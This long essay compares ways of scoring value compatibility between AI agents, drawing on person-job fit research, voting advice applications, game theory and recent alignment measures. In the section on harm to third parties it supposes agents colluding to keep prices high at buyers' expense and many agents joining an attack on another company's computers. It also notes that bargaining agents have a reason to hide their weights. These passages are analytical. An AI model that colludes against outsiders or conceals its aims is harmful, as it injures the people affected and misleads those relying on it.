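There are many more than four measures to choose from. *A Comparison of Measures for Assessing Profile Similarity in Dyads* (Carlier, Karch et al., 2024) collected 88 formulas and dropped 45 that duplicated others, often failed to return a usable value, or barely distinguished one pair from another. It applied the remaining 43 to five sets of emotion ratings, from couples and from people in different cultures, and grouped the formulas whose results rose and fell together. The sum of absolute differences, on which the overlap score depends, fell in one group, cosine similarity in another, and Kendall's correlation in a third. Value profiles might group the formulas somewhat differently, but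 the formulas in the example clearly aren't interchangeable.

The same data exposed a problem that probably affects AI agents too. Most people report more happiness than anger, so almost any two people's raw emotion profiles correlate highly, even if they have nothing particular in common. Carlier and colleagues therefore recommend subtracting each item's average score before comparing profiles whenever a shared pattern like this would distort the comparison. Several of the studies of language models' values found that the models share many priorities, so two agents' raw profiles will often look alike for the same reason. In the example, if the average agent weighted all five values equally, subtracting that average would change the cosine for A and B from 0.83 to −0.45.

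A centred score shows whether two agents are more alike than agents usually are, which helps a developer choose among many partners, but it doesn't show whether the two will clash. If every agent on the market puts privacy first, centring removes that agreement from the score, even though the agreement still prevents conflicts over privacy.

### Edwards's critique and alternative

In 1993 Jeffrey Edwards, who studies how well employees fit their jobs, objected that similarity indices don't show which value differs or in which direction. The overlap score has both problems. B scores 0.80 with A because it gives reversibility 0.20 less weight and speed 0.20 more. A partner that matched A except for giving reversibility 0.20 more weight and privacy 0.20 less would also score 0.80. A's principal would have to worry about rash deletions from B and leaks from the other partner, but the score doesn't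 distinguish these risks.

Edwards's remedy is to keep both profiles and let data on outcomes show how they combine. Edwards (2007), in *Polynomial Regression and Response Surface Methodology*, starts from the formulas themselves. Suppose that in many pairs, one agent hands over files and the other processes them. *X* is the first agent's weight on reversibility, *Y* is the second's, and *Z* is a reviewer's rating of the joint work. A researcher who believes in similarity would predict *Z* from the squared difference:

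*Z* = *b*₀ + *b*₁(*X* − *Y*)² + *e*,

where *e* is the error and the *b*s are numbers that the data determine. Multiplying out the bracket gives

*Z* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*X*² − 2*b*₁*XY* + *b*₁*Y*² + *e*.

Written this way, the formula contains four assumptions. *X* on its own has no effect, and neither does *Y*. The two squares have the same coefficient, and the coefficient on *XY* is exactly −2 times that number. Edwards replaces this with an equation that leaves every coefficient free:

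*Z* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*X* + *b*₂*Y* + *b*₃*X*² + *b*₄*XY* + *b*₅*Y*² + *e*.

The researcher fits the regression and checks whether *b*₁ and *b*₂ are 0, whether *b*₃ equals *b*₅, and whether *b*₄ equals −2*b*₃. If all of these hold, the squared difference was a fair summary. Edwards reports that data usually don't satisfy these assumptions.

Absolute differences require one more variable, set to 0 when *X* is larger and 1 when *Y* is larger, so that the slopes can change where the two weights cross. A researcher can then test whether too much of a value does the same damage as too little. The overlap score adds up the gaps, so it also assumes that a gap of 0.10 on cost matters as much as a gap of 0.10 on reversibility. Cosine similarity is harder to test because it divides by the vector lengths and so can't be expanded into separate terms.

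Edwards applies the method to 358 job seekers who reported how much variety a job offered (*X*), how much they wanted (*Y*), and how satisfied they were with it (*Z*). With both amounts measured from the midpoint of their scales, the fitted equation was

*Z* = 5.628 + 0.314*X* − 0.118*Y* − 0.145*X*² + 0.299*XY* − 0.102*Y*².

Four cases show what a difference score would have missed:

| Variety offered (*X*) | Variety wanted (*Y*) | Squared difference | Predicted satisfaction |
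|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 5.88 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 5.48 |
| 1 | −1 | 4 | 5.51 |
| −1 | 1 | 4 | 4.65 |

Too little variety lowered satisfaction far more than too much did, although the squared difference is 4 in both cases. People with a perfect match were also more satisfied when the job offered a lot of variety than when it offered little. The equation explained only 16 percent of the variation in satisfaction, and the coefficients on *Y* and *Y*² were not statistically significant, so the small gap between 5.48 and 5.51 is not meaningful, but the larger gap between 5.51 and 4.65 is harder to dismiss.

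A difference score can also appear to work when similarity has no effect. Edwards's *Ten Difference Score Myths* (2001) describes research on whether employees are satisfied when a job meets their expectations. The difference between expectation and experience correlated with satisfaction, which seemed to confirm that they are. But when other researchers entered expectation and experience as separate variables, satisfaction depended on experience, whatever people had expected. Compatibility scores are open to the same error. If nearly all of A's partners care less about reversibility than A does, the partners with low scores will be those who care about it least, and they might cause trouble for any agent. A study that used only the score would wrongly attribute that trouble to their difference from A.

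Two apparent shortcuts don't avoid these problems. The first is to sort each value into "match" or "conflict" instead of measuring the gap, as the counts in Mnemom's exporter suggest. Edwards notes that cutting a normally distributed difference into three equal groups reduces the variation it explains by about 26 percent, much like discarding 28 percent of the sample. The second is to ask a person or a language model how well two profiles match. Edwards reanalysed a survey in which people had rated the actual amount, the wanted amount and the discrepancy for 13 features of a job. The discrepancy ratings were consistent with subtraction for only five features, and the two amounts typically explained 28 percent of the variation in those ratings. People asked for a difference evidently report something else as well, and whether a language model does better would need to be checked.

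Edwards's critique also holds for values, the subject closest to compatibility scores. Edwards and Cable (2009) tested the common belief that employees do best when their values match their organisation's. They entered the two sets of values into the analysis separately, and the results often did not fit the pattern in which a match is best.

### The case for similarity indices

Some researchers defend indices on the ground that comparing separate traits can't show whether two people's overall patterns suit each other. *The Actor, Partner, Similarity Effects of Personality*, a study of Chinese couples, cites earlier findings that similarity across the whole personality profile predicts marital satisfaction more strongly and consistently than similarity on any one trait. *Trait emotion regulation similarity and well-being* likens a profile correlation to an omnibus test, which checks for overall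 similarity before anyone looks for its source. It also notes that the correlation misses similarity on specific traits, and that two people's profiles may correlate highly just because both people resemble the average person.

*Measurement of person-environment fit* (1987) compared indices for matching people to jobs. Measures of profile shape did best, but they explained anywhere from 3 to 30 percent of the variation in satisfaction. An index that explained 30 percent would be useful for screening partners, but one that explained 3 percent would be nearly worthless.

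Polynomial regression is also demanding to use. *Further insight and additional inference methods for polynomial regression* names its complexity as one of the main arguments against it. With five values and five terms for each, the researcher must estimate 25 coefficients besides the constant. Because an agent's fifth weight follows from the other four, the researcher can't estimate all 25 separately and would have to drop some terms.

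For AI agents, a more serious obstacle to regression is that it needs a record of joint work, which nobody seems to have collected yet, whereas an index needs only the two profiles. This is a good reason to use an index provisionally, but it doesn't weaken Edwards's objection, because the squared difference still rests on the same four assumptions when nobody has the data to test them.

As one intermediate option, a protocol could report scatter and shape as two numbers. *Similarity and Positivity of Personality Profiles Consistently Predict Relationship Satisfaction in Dyads* similarly splits an older index that combined the distance between partners with how extreme their scores were, and uses each as a separate predictor. For screening job applicants, *Personality-based profile matching in personnel selection* (2013) recommends ordinary linear regression on the traits, but advises employers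 who insist on matching to use a similarity index rather than a desired band for each trait.

### Evidence from voting advice applications

The choice of formula matters in practice because real profiles can give different results under different formulas. The best evidence for this comes from voting advice applications, websites that ask voters for their opinions on a few dozen policy statements and name the party that fits best. Much like a coherence check, they use a formula to compare two lists of positions and then make a recommendation. Many people act on the result. Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz combined 22 studies with 73,673 participants and found an effect on vote choice, with an odds ratio of 1.44, where 1 would mean no effect. The more rigorous experiments found weaker effects.

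In *The design effects of voting advice applications*, Louwerse and Rosema (2014) used real users' answers to StemWijzer, a popular Dutch voting advice application, to recalculate their matches under other methods. They varied the distance formula and the spatial model, which determines how answers become positions. A spatial model might treat every statement as its own dimension or combine the statements into a few broad axes, such as left against right. A majority of users would have received different advice under a different spatial model, even though their answers and the parties' answers stayed the same. The method also affected how often each party was the top match across all users, so a designer's technical decision can favour one party.

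This result may not transfer directly to agents. StemWijzer ranks many parties, and a tiny change in the method can swap the top two when they are nearly tied for a voter. A check on a single pair has no runner-up, so its result may change less easily, except when the score is close to the threshold. Choosing a spatial model also involves more than choosing a formula, because the model determines what counts as a dimension. For agents, this is closer to deciding whether privacy and reversibility are separate values or two parts of security. Changing only the distance formula may have a smaller effect. Trechsel, of the University of Lucerne, reports preliminary findings from a comparison of the algorithms behind three European applications, in which linear distances did better than non-linear ones. The algorithms could differ markedly when the opinions of voters and parties varied widely.

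Agents from unrelated developers are also likely to vary widely. A voter who gets a surprising recommendation can check it against the party's programme, but the software that connects two agents acts on the number without such a check.

### What could justify a formula

Designers of voting advice applications have seldom explained their choice of formula. Otjes and Louwerse (2014), in *Spatial models in voting advice applications*, found that designers who place voters on a political map justify their spatial model only in very general terms. *A normative set of criteria to increase political competence* proposes judging a matching method by the application's stated aim, and argues that current applications fall short of their aims. The same test would suit a compatibility score. Its stated aim is to predict whether one agent will defeat what the other values, so its developer should be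 able to explain how a difference in weights leads to that harm in the given task.

The choice of formula depends on how differences in weights cause harm. If the agents will face many small decisions and each bit of extra weight on the wrong value does about the same harm, the overlap score is reasonable. If they can absorb small differences but large ones do disproportionate harm, squared differences fit better, and C becomes a safer partner for A than B is. If the task consists of choices between the full range of one value and the full range of another, the order of the weights determines each choice, which supports a rank measure. That measure should include only the pairs of values that conflict in the task, because Kendall's formula counts all ten pairs equally, even those the task never raises.

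None of the four formulas fits a case where a difference in weights is harmful in only one direction. Suppose A's developer needs a partner to process customer files and worries only about irreversible steps. A partner that gives reversibility more weight than A does is no threat, so the relevant number is the shortfall, which is A's weight minus the partner's, or zero if the partner's weight is higher. The shortfall is 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.20 for B and 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10 for C. The overlap score doesn't distinguish B from C, but B's shortfall is twice C's.

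In other tasks, a difference in values may do no harm. Xu and colleagues treat the distance between agents as worth preserving, because agents that represent different cultures are supposed to disagree. When their agents divided a public budget, the more diverse groups covered a wider range of social priorities. A distance is calculated the same way whether a large one is good or bad, so deciding which it is requires knowing the task.

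As in a validation study, the developer should settle this before calculating any scores, because the choice of formula can determine which agents pass. With a threshold of 0.85, B and C both qualify as partners for A under the Jaccard index, only C qualifies under cosine similarity, and neither qualifies under the overlap score. A written account can also be tested. If the harm depends on the shortfall in reversibility, the ratings of joint work in Edwards's regression should fall as the partner's weight on reversibility drops below A's, and stay level when it is above A's.

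Developers who can't yet give such an account can do what Carlier and colleagues suggest for researchers without a firm hypothesis, and calculate two or three very different measures to see whether they support the same conclusion. For A and B they don't, so the developers would have to look at the weights directly.

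## Why similar values can clash and different values can fit

All four formulas measure how similar two profiles are. A developer who uses them to predict compatibility can be misled, because agents with similar weights may work together badly and agents with different weights may work together well.

### Two agents and one machine

Two coding agents that share a server might each care only about progress on their own task. Each profile then has one entry, "progress", with a weight of 1.00, and their overlap score is 1.00, the highest possible. But one agent can't use the server while the other is using it, so each has a reason to take it first and keep it.

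Two agents that care only about whether Friday's software release works also have identical profiles, but this time both want the same state of the world. If one can make better use of the server, the other has no reason to object. They may still disagree about which bug to fix first, but that is a factual question they can settle with evidence.

Both developers in the first pair mean the same thing by "progress", so their conflict doesn't come from the naming problem. The word refers to a different task depending on which agent holds the value, as "my coat" refers to a different coat depending on the speaker. Philosophers call such values "agent-relative", as opposed to "agent-neutral" values like a working release. A card that lists values as single words doesn't show which kind they are.

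A developer could rewrite the entries as "progress on task 1" and "progress on task 2". The overlap score would then fall to 0, which correctly indicates a conflict over the server. But the score would also be 0 if each agent had its own server, and then they would never conflict. Whether they conflict depends on the number of servers, which neither profile includes.

### Bargaining over two issues

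Two agents that want opposite things can even benefit from weighting the issues differently. Suppose a buyer's agent is negotiating with a seller's agent. The buyer's agent wants early delivery and a long warranty, and the seller's agent wants late delivery and a short warranty. On each issue, an agent gets 1 point if it gets what it wants, 0 if the other agent does, and 0.5 if they settle halfway.

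In one version, the buyer's agent gives delivery a weight of 0.9 and the warranty 0.1, while the seller's agent has weights of 0.1 and 0.9. Their overlap score is 0.20. In the other version, both agents give delivery 0.9 and the warranty 0.1, so their overlap score is 1.00. The possible deals are worth the following to the buyer's agent and the seller's agent, in that order:

| Deal | Different weights (overlap 0.20) | Same weights (overlap 1.00) |
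|---|---|---|
| Buyer wins delivery, seller wins warranty | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.1 |
| Seller wins delivery, buyer wins warranty | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.9 |
| They meet in the middle on both | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Buyer wins both | 1.0 and 0 | 1.0 and 0 |

If two agents weight the issues differently, each can concede the issue it hardly cares about and win the one it cares about most, so each gains 0.9. If their weights are the same, their gains total 1.0 under every deal, so one agent can gain only what the other loses.

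This holds for any number of issues on which two agents want opposite results. The best total comes from letting the agent with the larger weight win each issue, so it equals the sum of the larger weights. The overlap score equals the sum of the smaller ones. Since all the weights add up to 2, the best total is 2 minus the overlap score, and more similar agents have less to gain from a deal. If the agents want the same result on every issue, each can get 1.0 whatever its weights are. A and B have an overlap score of 0.80, but their weights don't show whether they want the same results. Their best total would be 1.20 if they wanted opposite results on all five values and 2.00 if they wanted the same ones.

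Each agent prefers 0.9 to 0.5 on its own scale, so both have a reason to trade even though profiles don't provide the common unit needed to add up their gains. The more practical problem is discovering the trade, because both agents also have a reason to hide the weights that make it possible, as the hurried buyer's agent does when it plays down speed.

### Comparing payoffs

A developer can avoid some of these errors by comparing the agents' payoffs, which in game theory are numbers for how good each outcome is for each player. For the old customer files, A's payoff is 0.05 from deletion and 0.35 from archiving. B's payoffs are 0.25 and 0.15, and C's are 0.15 and 0.25. A and C both do better with archiving, while B does better with deletion, even though A has an overlap score of 0.80 with both B and C.

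Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, asked on the forum LessWrong, *How can we quantify player alignment in 2x2 normal-form games?* A 2x2 normal-form game is a table of payoffs for two players with two options each. Turner started from the common view that players are maximally aligned when they always receive the same payoff as each other, and maximally unaligned when their payoffs always add up to the same total. He wanted a number that also covers the cases in between.

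One reply suggested using the correlation between the two players' payoffs. It is +1 if their interests coincide, −1 if one's gain is always the other's loss, and 0 if the payoffs are unrelated. For the customer files, it is +1 for A and C and −1 for A and B, so it at least orders the two pairs correctly.

Correlation counts every outcome equally, including those that neither agent would choose. Suppose two agents choose between a plan worth 3 to the first and 2 to the second, and a plan worth 2 and 3. The correlation is −1. Adding a third plan worth −10 to both raises it to 0.99, even though the agents still disagree about the only two plans that either would consider. Correlation also doesn't depend on how the agents behave, and because it is symmetric, it can't reflect a case where one agent looks after its partner's interests and the partner doesn't do the same.

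The prisoner's dilemma illustrates the last two faults. Montes and Sierra (2020), in *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, use these payoffs, with the first agent's payoff listed first:

| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| First agent cooperates | 6, 6 | 0, 9 |
| First agent defects | 9, 0 | 3, 3 |

In this version, an agent that cooperates loses 3 and gives the other agent 6. For example, it might document its changes to a shared codebase, which takes time but saves the other agent twice as much. Each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The correlation is −0.80 whether they cooperate or not.

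Other replies to Turner proposed quite different measures. One marks each player's best outcome for every choice the other might make, then counts how many of these preferred outcomes the players share. Another compares the players' total payoff with the worst possible total and with the total if each separately got its highest payoff. A third asks how much a player would have to care about the other's payoff before it gave up some of its own. Vanessa Kosoy's answer, which Turner thought had solved the problem, looks at how well one player's choice turns out for the other. For the effect of agent *j* on agent *i*, her coefficient is

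(*i*'s actual payoff − the worst *j* could have given it) / (the best *j* could have given it − the worst *j* could have given it).

Applied to the table above, the measures give these results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation of payoffs | −0.80 |
| Shared preferred outcomes | 0.50 |
| Total payoff, scaled | 0 if both defect, 0.50 if both cooperate |
| Concern for the partner needed to cooperate | The partner's payoff must count at least half as much as one's own |
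| Kosoy's coefficient | 0 for an agent that defects, 1 for one that cooperates |

The only preferred outcome the agents share is mutual defection, which both like less than mutual cooperation, so the 0.50 in the second row is hardly evidence of a good fit. Commenters found other counterexamples to that measure, including a game it rates as 50 percent aligned even though both players would readily settle on the outcome that is best for both.

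People in the replies also disagreed about what to measure. One commenter argued that the payoffs alone determine alignment. Turner replied that two partners facing the same payoffs can behave differently, and that one that makes itself worse off by harming you is less aligned with you than one that doesn't. Kosoy's coefficient measures behaviour, so a selfless agent can get a perfect 1 even in a game where the two players' interests are completely opposed. To use the coefficient for prediction, a developer has to assume how the partner will choose, for example that it picks whatever is best by its own values.

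This works well for the customer files because it separates two partners that the overlap score rates the same. If B decides, its weights lead it to delete the files. A then gets 0.05, the worst B could have given it, so the coefficient is 0. If C decides, it archives the files, and the coefficient is 1. But the coefficient ignores the size of the stakes, so B would still get 0 if its choice made a difference of only 0.01 to A. It is also undefined when the partner's choice makes no difference to the other agent. Turner suggests treating that case as a 1, since the partner can't act against the other agent's interests.

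Some game theorists divide a game into parts instead of giving it one score. In the simplest version, the common part is the average of the two payoffs in each cell, and the competitive part is half the difference between them. For the prisoner's dilemma above, the common part is highest when both agents cooperate (6, against 4.5 if one defects and 3 if both do), while the competitive part favours whichever agent defects alone. This is why the agents can both gain from cooperating but still can't trust each other.

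*Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) gives a finer division into four parts, one of which holds the payoffs that a player's own choice can't affect. A developer should check what such a method means by "aligned". *Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest* (2025) describes a division of any game into an aligned part and an anti-aligned part. In the aligned part, a single function describes all the players' incentives. The prisoner's dilemma fits entirely into this part because a function that rises by 3 whenever either agent switches to defecting describes both agents' incentives. Those incentives are aligned only in the sense that both push towards the outcome where each agent gets 3 instead of 6.

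### Scoring the rules that agents follow

Agents usually make many decisions in a joint task, and each one affects the next. Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, score a norm, meaning a rule of conduct, by how well the events it leads to serve a value. Their model treats the world as a set of states, with actions that move it from one state to another. For each value, an agent has a preference between −1 and 1 for every such move, where a positive number means that the new state is better. A path is a sequence of moves that the norm allows. The norm's alignment with the value is the average preference over all the moves on all the paths:

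alignment = (sum of the preferences for every move on every path) / (total number of moves).

Listing every path is rarely practical, so Montes and Sierra recommend sampling them. They simulate 10,000 runs of the prisoner's dilemma, each ten rounds long, and measure how well the agents' strategies serve equality and personal gain. For equality, the preference is 1 when the agents have earned the same total and −1 when one of them has everything. For personal gain, payoffs of 0, 3, 6 and 9 in a round count as −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1.

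These definitions give the same result as the two pairs of coding agents. Two agents that value only equality always have the same preference, because a state equal for one is equal for the other, so neither has a reason to exploit its partner. Two agents that value only personal gain also have identical profiles, but each raises its own score by 2/3 per round by defecting, whatever the other does. If both defect, each scores −1/3, although both would have scored 1/3 by cooperating. Valuing equality doesn't guarantee a good outcome, though, because two agents that always defect stay equally poor and still score a perfect 1 on equality.

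Because the method scores norms, a developer can use it to look for a rule that lets a difficult pair work together. A and B disagree about deleting the old customer files, but they could adopt a rule that nobody deletes a file until it has been archived for a month. B would do slightly worse by its own weights, and A would do much better. The developer could compare this rule with others before deciding whether to reject the pair.

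In *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023), Barez and Torr adapt the method and apply it to a self-driving car that can be in a safe state, an unsafe state or an accident. Under the rule "always drive slowly", the car stays in the safe state, so the preference doesn't change and the rule scores 0 for safety. Under "drive fast when safe", the car can move from safe to unsafe, which lowers the preference by 0.2, and from there to an accident, which lowers it by another 0.4. This rule's average score over the possible paths is about −0.22.

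Their example also shows how much the score depends on the preference function. Driving slowly scores 0 because the function measures change, so a rule that kept the car in an unsafe state would also score 0. Montes and Sierra's equality function depends only on the new state, so it gives a high score to a rule that maintains equality. Barez and Torr also treat all paths as equally likely, so a rare accident counts as much as a common one. They acknowledge that nobody has tested their version empirically.

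Someone also has to supply the preferences. For A and B, the developers would have to work out how much each value gains or loses with every move, which takes far more work than exchanging two rows of weights. Osman and d'Inverno (2024) write in *A Computational Framework for Human Values* that no foundational computational model of human values had been proposed before theirs, even though Osman co-wrote the 2021 paper.

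### Conflicting goals in a problem area

Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, enter conflict into the calculation directly. They divide a situation into problem areas, and each agent has at most one goal in each area, with a weight from 0 to 1 for how much it cares. For every pair of goals, a number *c* from 0 to 1 gives the probability that the two are incompatible. Misalignment in an area is the average, over all pairs of agents *i* and *j*, of

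*c*ᵢⱼ × √(*w*ᵢ*w*ⱼ),

where *w*ᵢ and *w*ⱼ are the two agents' weights. Overall misalignment is the average over the areas. A conflict therefore counts most when both agents care about it, and not at all when one of them doesn't.

Shared priorities raise the overlap score, but they also raise this measure of misalignment when the agents want opposite results. In the bargaining example, the agents disagree in this way on both issues, so *c* is 1 each time. If both agents give delivery a weight of 0.9 and the warranty a weight of 0.1, the products are also 0.9 and 0.1, and overall misalignment is 0.50. If one agent's weights are swapped, both products are √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, and overall misalignment is 0.30. The measure correctly rates the second pair as the better match, although that pair's overlap score is far lower.

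Kierans and colleagues illustrate the measure with a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommender system. When the customer shops for groceries, all three parties benefit from a quick and convenient order. The researchers set each conflict at 0.1, which gives a misalignment of 0.09. When the customer shops for household items, they want to avoid impulse purchases, the retailer wants to move its stock, and the recommender wants to maximise the value of the order:

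| Pair | Conflict | Weights | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer and retailer | 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.32 |
| Customer and recommender | 0.9 | 0.6 and 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Retailer and recommender | 0.3 | 0.7 and 1.0 | 0.25 |

The average for household items is 0.42, and overall misalignment is 0.26. The same three parties fit together well for one task and badly for another, so the overall figure doesn't accurately describe their fit on either task.

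Averaging over areas can also hide a serious conflict. In a second case, the researchers compare the goals of a self-driving car and a pedestrian in eight areas, such as avoiding a collision with a pedestrian and stopping at red lights. Even with every conflict set to the maximum, overall misalignment stays low because most areas have small weights. With the published weights, the car and the pedestrian have a misalignment of 0.70 on pedestrian collisions, but only 0.21 on average over the eight areas.

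The measure's main weakness is the source of its numbers. Kierans and colleagues chose the conflict values in the shopping example to illustrate the method, and they estimated the pedestrian's weights. An agent with no stated goal in an area also counts as having no conflict there, so a developer can improve a score by leaving a goal out. Two developers could use the formula before a joint task, but they would first have to agree on how likely their agents' goals are to conflict, which is most of what they wanted to learn from the score.

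### When differences are the purpose

Some tasks need agents that disagree, such as one that writes code and another that looks for mistakes in it. Xu and colleagues study another case, multicultural groups, and measure a group's diversity in two ways. Pairwise diversity is the average distance between all pairs of agents. Structural diversity averages only the distances in the shortest set of links that connects every agent, which leaves out distances that add little information. The straight-line distance between profiles is 0.28 for A and B, 0.20 for A and C, and 0.20 for B and C, so the pairwise average is 0.23. The links from A to C and from C to B already connect all three agents, so the structural average is 0.20.

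They also measured alignment, meaning how closely each agent's survey answers matched the most common answers in its assigned country. They used agents for Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand, and ran the group on each of 18 language models. Alignment and pairwise diversity were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.12, though 18 groups are too few to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction (the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.56 to 0.37). Agents based on Grok 3 matched their countries well on average but gave answers similar to each other's. Agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro differed more from each other but matched their countries less well.

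None of the 18 groups was as diverse as the human populations, so the researchers tried to close the gap. They first let the five agents run on different models and evaluated all 1.89 million combinations. The most diverse combination scored 1.65 points higher than the nearest single-model group on a scale from 0 to 100, but was still well below the human level. Next, they tried every set of five cultures from a list of 19, using three recent models. The most diverse sets scored only 29.2 to 35.5, depending on the model. Adding more agents widened the gap between the groups and the corresponding human populations.

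Agents became more alike when they saw each other's answers before giving their own. Diversity fell in every group tested, by 1.27 points on average after one round. Some groups continued to lose diversity over five rounds, and none returned to its original level. The drop is small, and answering a survey is very different from doing a job together. But if agents also adapt to their partners in this way during a joint task, a profile measured beforehand may be out of date by the end. For example, a reviewing agent chosen for its caution could become less cautious as it works with a hastier partner.

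Xu and colleagues had each agent choose four of 13 public projects in each of 20 votes on dividing a public budget. The diverse groups showed a wider range of priorities, but the researchers don't claim that diversity caused this, because the groups they compared also represented different countries, which may explain the difference.

A developer who admitted only agents with high overlap scores would tend to build a group with little diversity. That may suit a team that has to follow one policy, but it would be a mistake when choosing a panel to represent many people or a reviewer to notice what others miss.

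### Harm to third parties

Two agents can fit together well at someone else's expense. For example, two sellers' agents might each earn 5 when they compete on price and 8 when both keep prices high, while the higher prices cost buyers 10. Each agent has good reason to keep prices high if it can rely on the other to do the same. Any measure that covers only these two agents will count their cooperation as a success, even though buyers lose 10 and the sellers gain only 6 between them.

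The shopping example is a milder version of this. For household items, the misalignment between the retailer and its recommender is only 0.25, so a check between those two would show a reasonably good fit. That check would leave out the customer, whose misalignment with the recommender is 0.70. Kierans and colleagues point out that an agent can even be aligned with an adversary of its own developer or owner. The harm could also be much larger, for instance if hundreds of agents that fit together well joined in an attack on another company's computers.

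A developer can add the affected outsiders to the calculation as extra parties, but has to find another source for their goals and weights because a bystander has no card to exchange. Averaging can also hide the outsiders' conflicts. If the retailer used ten identical recommenders instead of one, the ten would have no measured conflict with each other, and misalignment for household items would fall from 0.42 to 0.15, even though the customer would now face ten systems pushing impulse purchases. The developer should therefore look at the customer's conflicts separately, which stay at 0.32 with the retailer and 0.70 with each recommender.

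## What one number loses, and rules that lose less

B and C each have an overlap score of 0.80 with A, but they would get in A's way over different decisions.

Choice one is between a fast option that nobody can undo and a slow option that someone can. The fast option gets 1 point for speed and 0 for reversibility, the slow one gets 0 and 1, and both get 0.5 on the other three values. The decision about the old customer files has this form. Choice two is between a cheap option, with 1 point for cost and 0 for privacy, and a private option, with 0 and 1. Again, both get 0.5 on everything else. Multiplying the points by each agent's weights gives these preferences:

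| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice one | Reversible, by 0.30 | Fast, by 0.10 | Reversible, by 0.10 |
| Choice two | Private, by 0.10 | Private, by 0.10 | Cheap, by 0.10 |

A and B disagree about choice one and agree about choice two, while A and C do the reverse. Both pairs score 0.80, so the scores give A's developer no reason to prefer B or C. But the developer should prefer C if the joint task has many deletions and other steps that can't be undone, and B if it consists of choosing between suppliers that charge less and suppliers that collect less customer data.

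The overlap score is also the same from either side, so it can't show which agent has more to lose. An agent's loss is how much worse an outcome is, by that agent's values, than the best it could have had. A loses 0.30 when B makes choice one, while B loses only 0.10 when A makes it. Each figure is on the agent's own scale, so we can't conclude that A's principal suffers three times as much as B's. But relative to everything else it cares about, A has a much stronger reason than B to insist on making choice one itself.

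Suppose the partner makes every decision, and a share *p* of the decisions have the form of choice one and the rest that of choice two. A's average loss is then 0.30*p* with B and 0.10(1 − *p*) with C. The two losses are equal when *p* is a quarter, so B is the better partner for A below that and C is better above it. Neither profile contains *p*, because *p* depends on the job.

### Many partners behind one score

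To turn A's profile into one that overlaps with the original at 0.80, a developer has to move 0.20 of the weight from some values to others. The score depends only on the amount moved.

With only three values, every possible profile is a point in a triangle, and the profiles with the same overlap with A form a hexagon around A's point. If that point is close to the triangle's edge, the hexagon is missing a corner or two. With five values, four weights can vary freely and determine the fifth, so the profiles fill a four-dimensional shape. Those that overlap with A at exactly 0.80 form a three-dimensional surface inside it, so knowing the score fixes one dimension and leaves three open. Cosine similarity gives a surface of a different shape but also leaves three dimensions open.

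Twelve of the partners on this surface are easy to list. A has at least 0.20 of weight on each of privacy, reversibility and transparency, and moving 0.20 from any one of these to any of the other four values gives a different partner. B is one of the twelve, with 0.20 moved from reversibility to speed. Another has all its transparency weight moved to speed, so it would skip keeping a log to save even the slightest amount of time. C mixes these transfers, with 0.10 less than A on both privacy and reversibility and 0.10 more on both speed and cost.

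These partners share the same limit on how much A can lose from their choices. The option a partner chooses scores at least as high by the partner's weights as the one A would have picked, so A can rate it lower only because its own weights differ. Since two options can't differ by more than 1 point on any value, A's loss can't exceed the sum of the absolute differences between the weights, which is 0.40 for every partner with an overlap of 0.80. C can reach this limit when choosing between an option that is best on speed and cost and one that is best on privacy and reversibility. C is indifferent because each pair of values adds up to 0.40 in its profile, but A rates the options at 0.20 and 0.60. B can come as close to the limit as we like. The overlap score therefore measures the largest loss a partner could cause A in any conceivable decision, but not what the partner will do in the decisions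 in the task.

### Values without a common measure

So far, each agent has had exact weights, but a principal may not have any. Someone who cares about both privacy and transparency might be unable to name a rate at which they would trade one for the other, even after long thought. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, calls two things incommensurable if they "lack a common measure", but she warns that philosophers have used the word for a jumble of related ideas. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (Andersson and Hsieh, revised 2025), two options are incommensurable if neither is better and they aren't equally good.

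The usual argument that the last two conditions can both hold relies on examples like one by the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone has to choose between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, any improvement to the legal career, such as a slightly higher salary, would make it the better choice. But a slightly higher salary doesn't seem to settle the matter, so the careers weren't equally good. Chang calls this the Small Improvement Argument.

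A hospital could face a similar choice between two plans for its agent, one that keeps patient records more private and one that lets outside auditors see more. If the hospital has no preference, a developer might choose weights that give both plans the same total. But then a £5 saving on either plan would make it the winner, and the hospital may well think that £5 shouldn't affect the choice. No weights can represent that attitude, because adding anything to one of two equal totals breaks the tie.

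Philosophers disagree about what such cases prove. Some think that the options are comparable and we just don't know enough to compare them. Others, including John Broome, attribute the difficulty to vagueness. It may be neither true nor false that one plan is better, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald. Chang thinks that the options are comparable in a fourth way, which she calls "on a par". Her example is Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, but it would be odd to call them exactly equal. To argue that they are comparable, she imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable to that last sculptor. If one small step can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Mozart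 is comparable to every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

On any of these views, a developer who writes 0.25 for privacy and 0.20 for transparency is being more precise than the principal. If the principal only lacks information, more questions or better facts would narrow the weights down. But if the values are incommensurable or on a par, no single weight is correct, however many questions the developer asks, and a profile that contains one misrepresents the principal.

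A range of weights does better. Suppose privacy and transparency are the only two values, and the hospital accepts any weight on privacy between 0.4 and 0.6. It calls one plan better only if every weight in that range favours it. A plan that is best on privacy and worst on transparency is then neither better nor worse than its opposite. As with Raz's two careers, adding 0.05 to one plan's score doesn't make it the better plan, because some weights in the range still favour the other.

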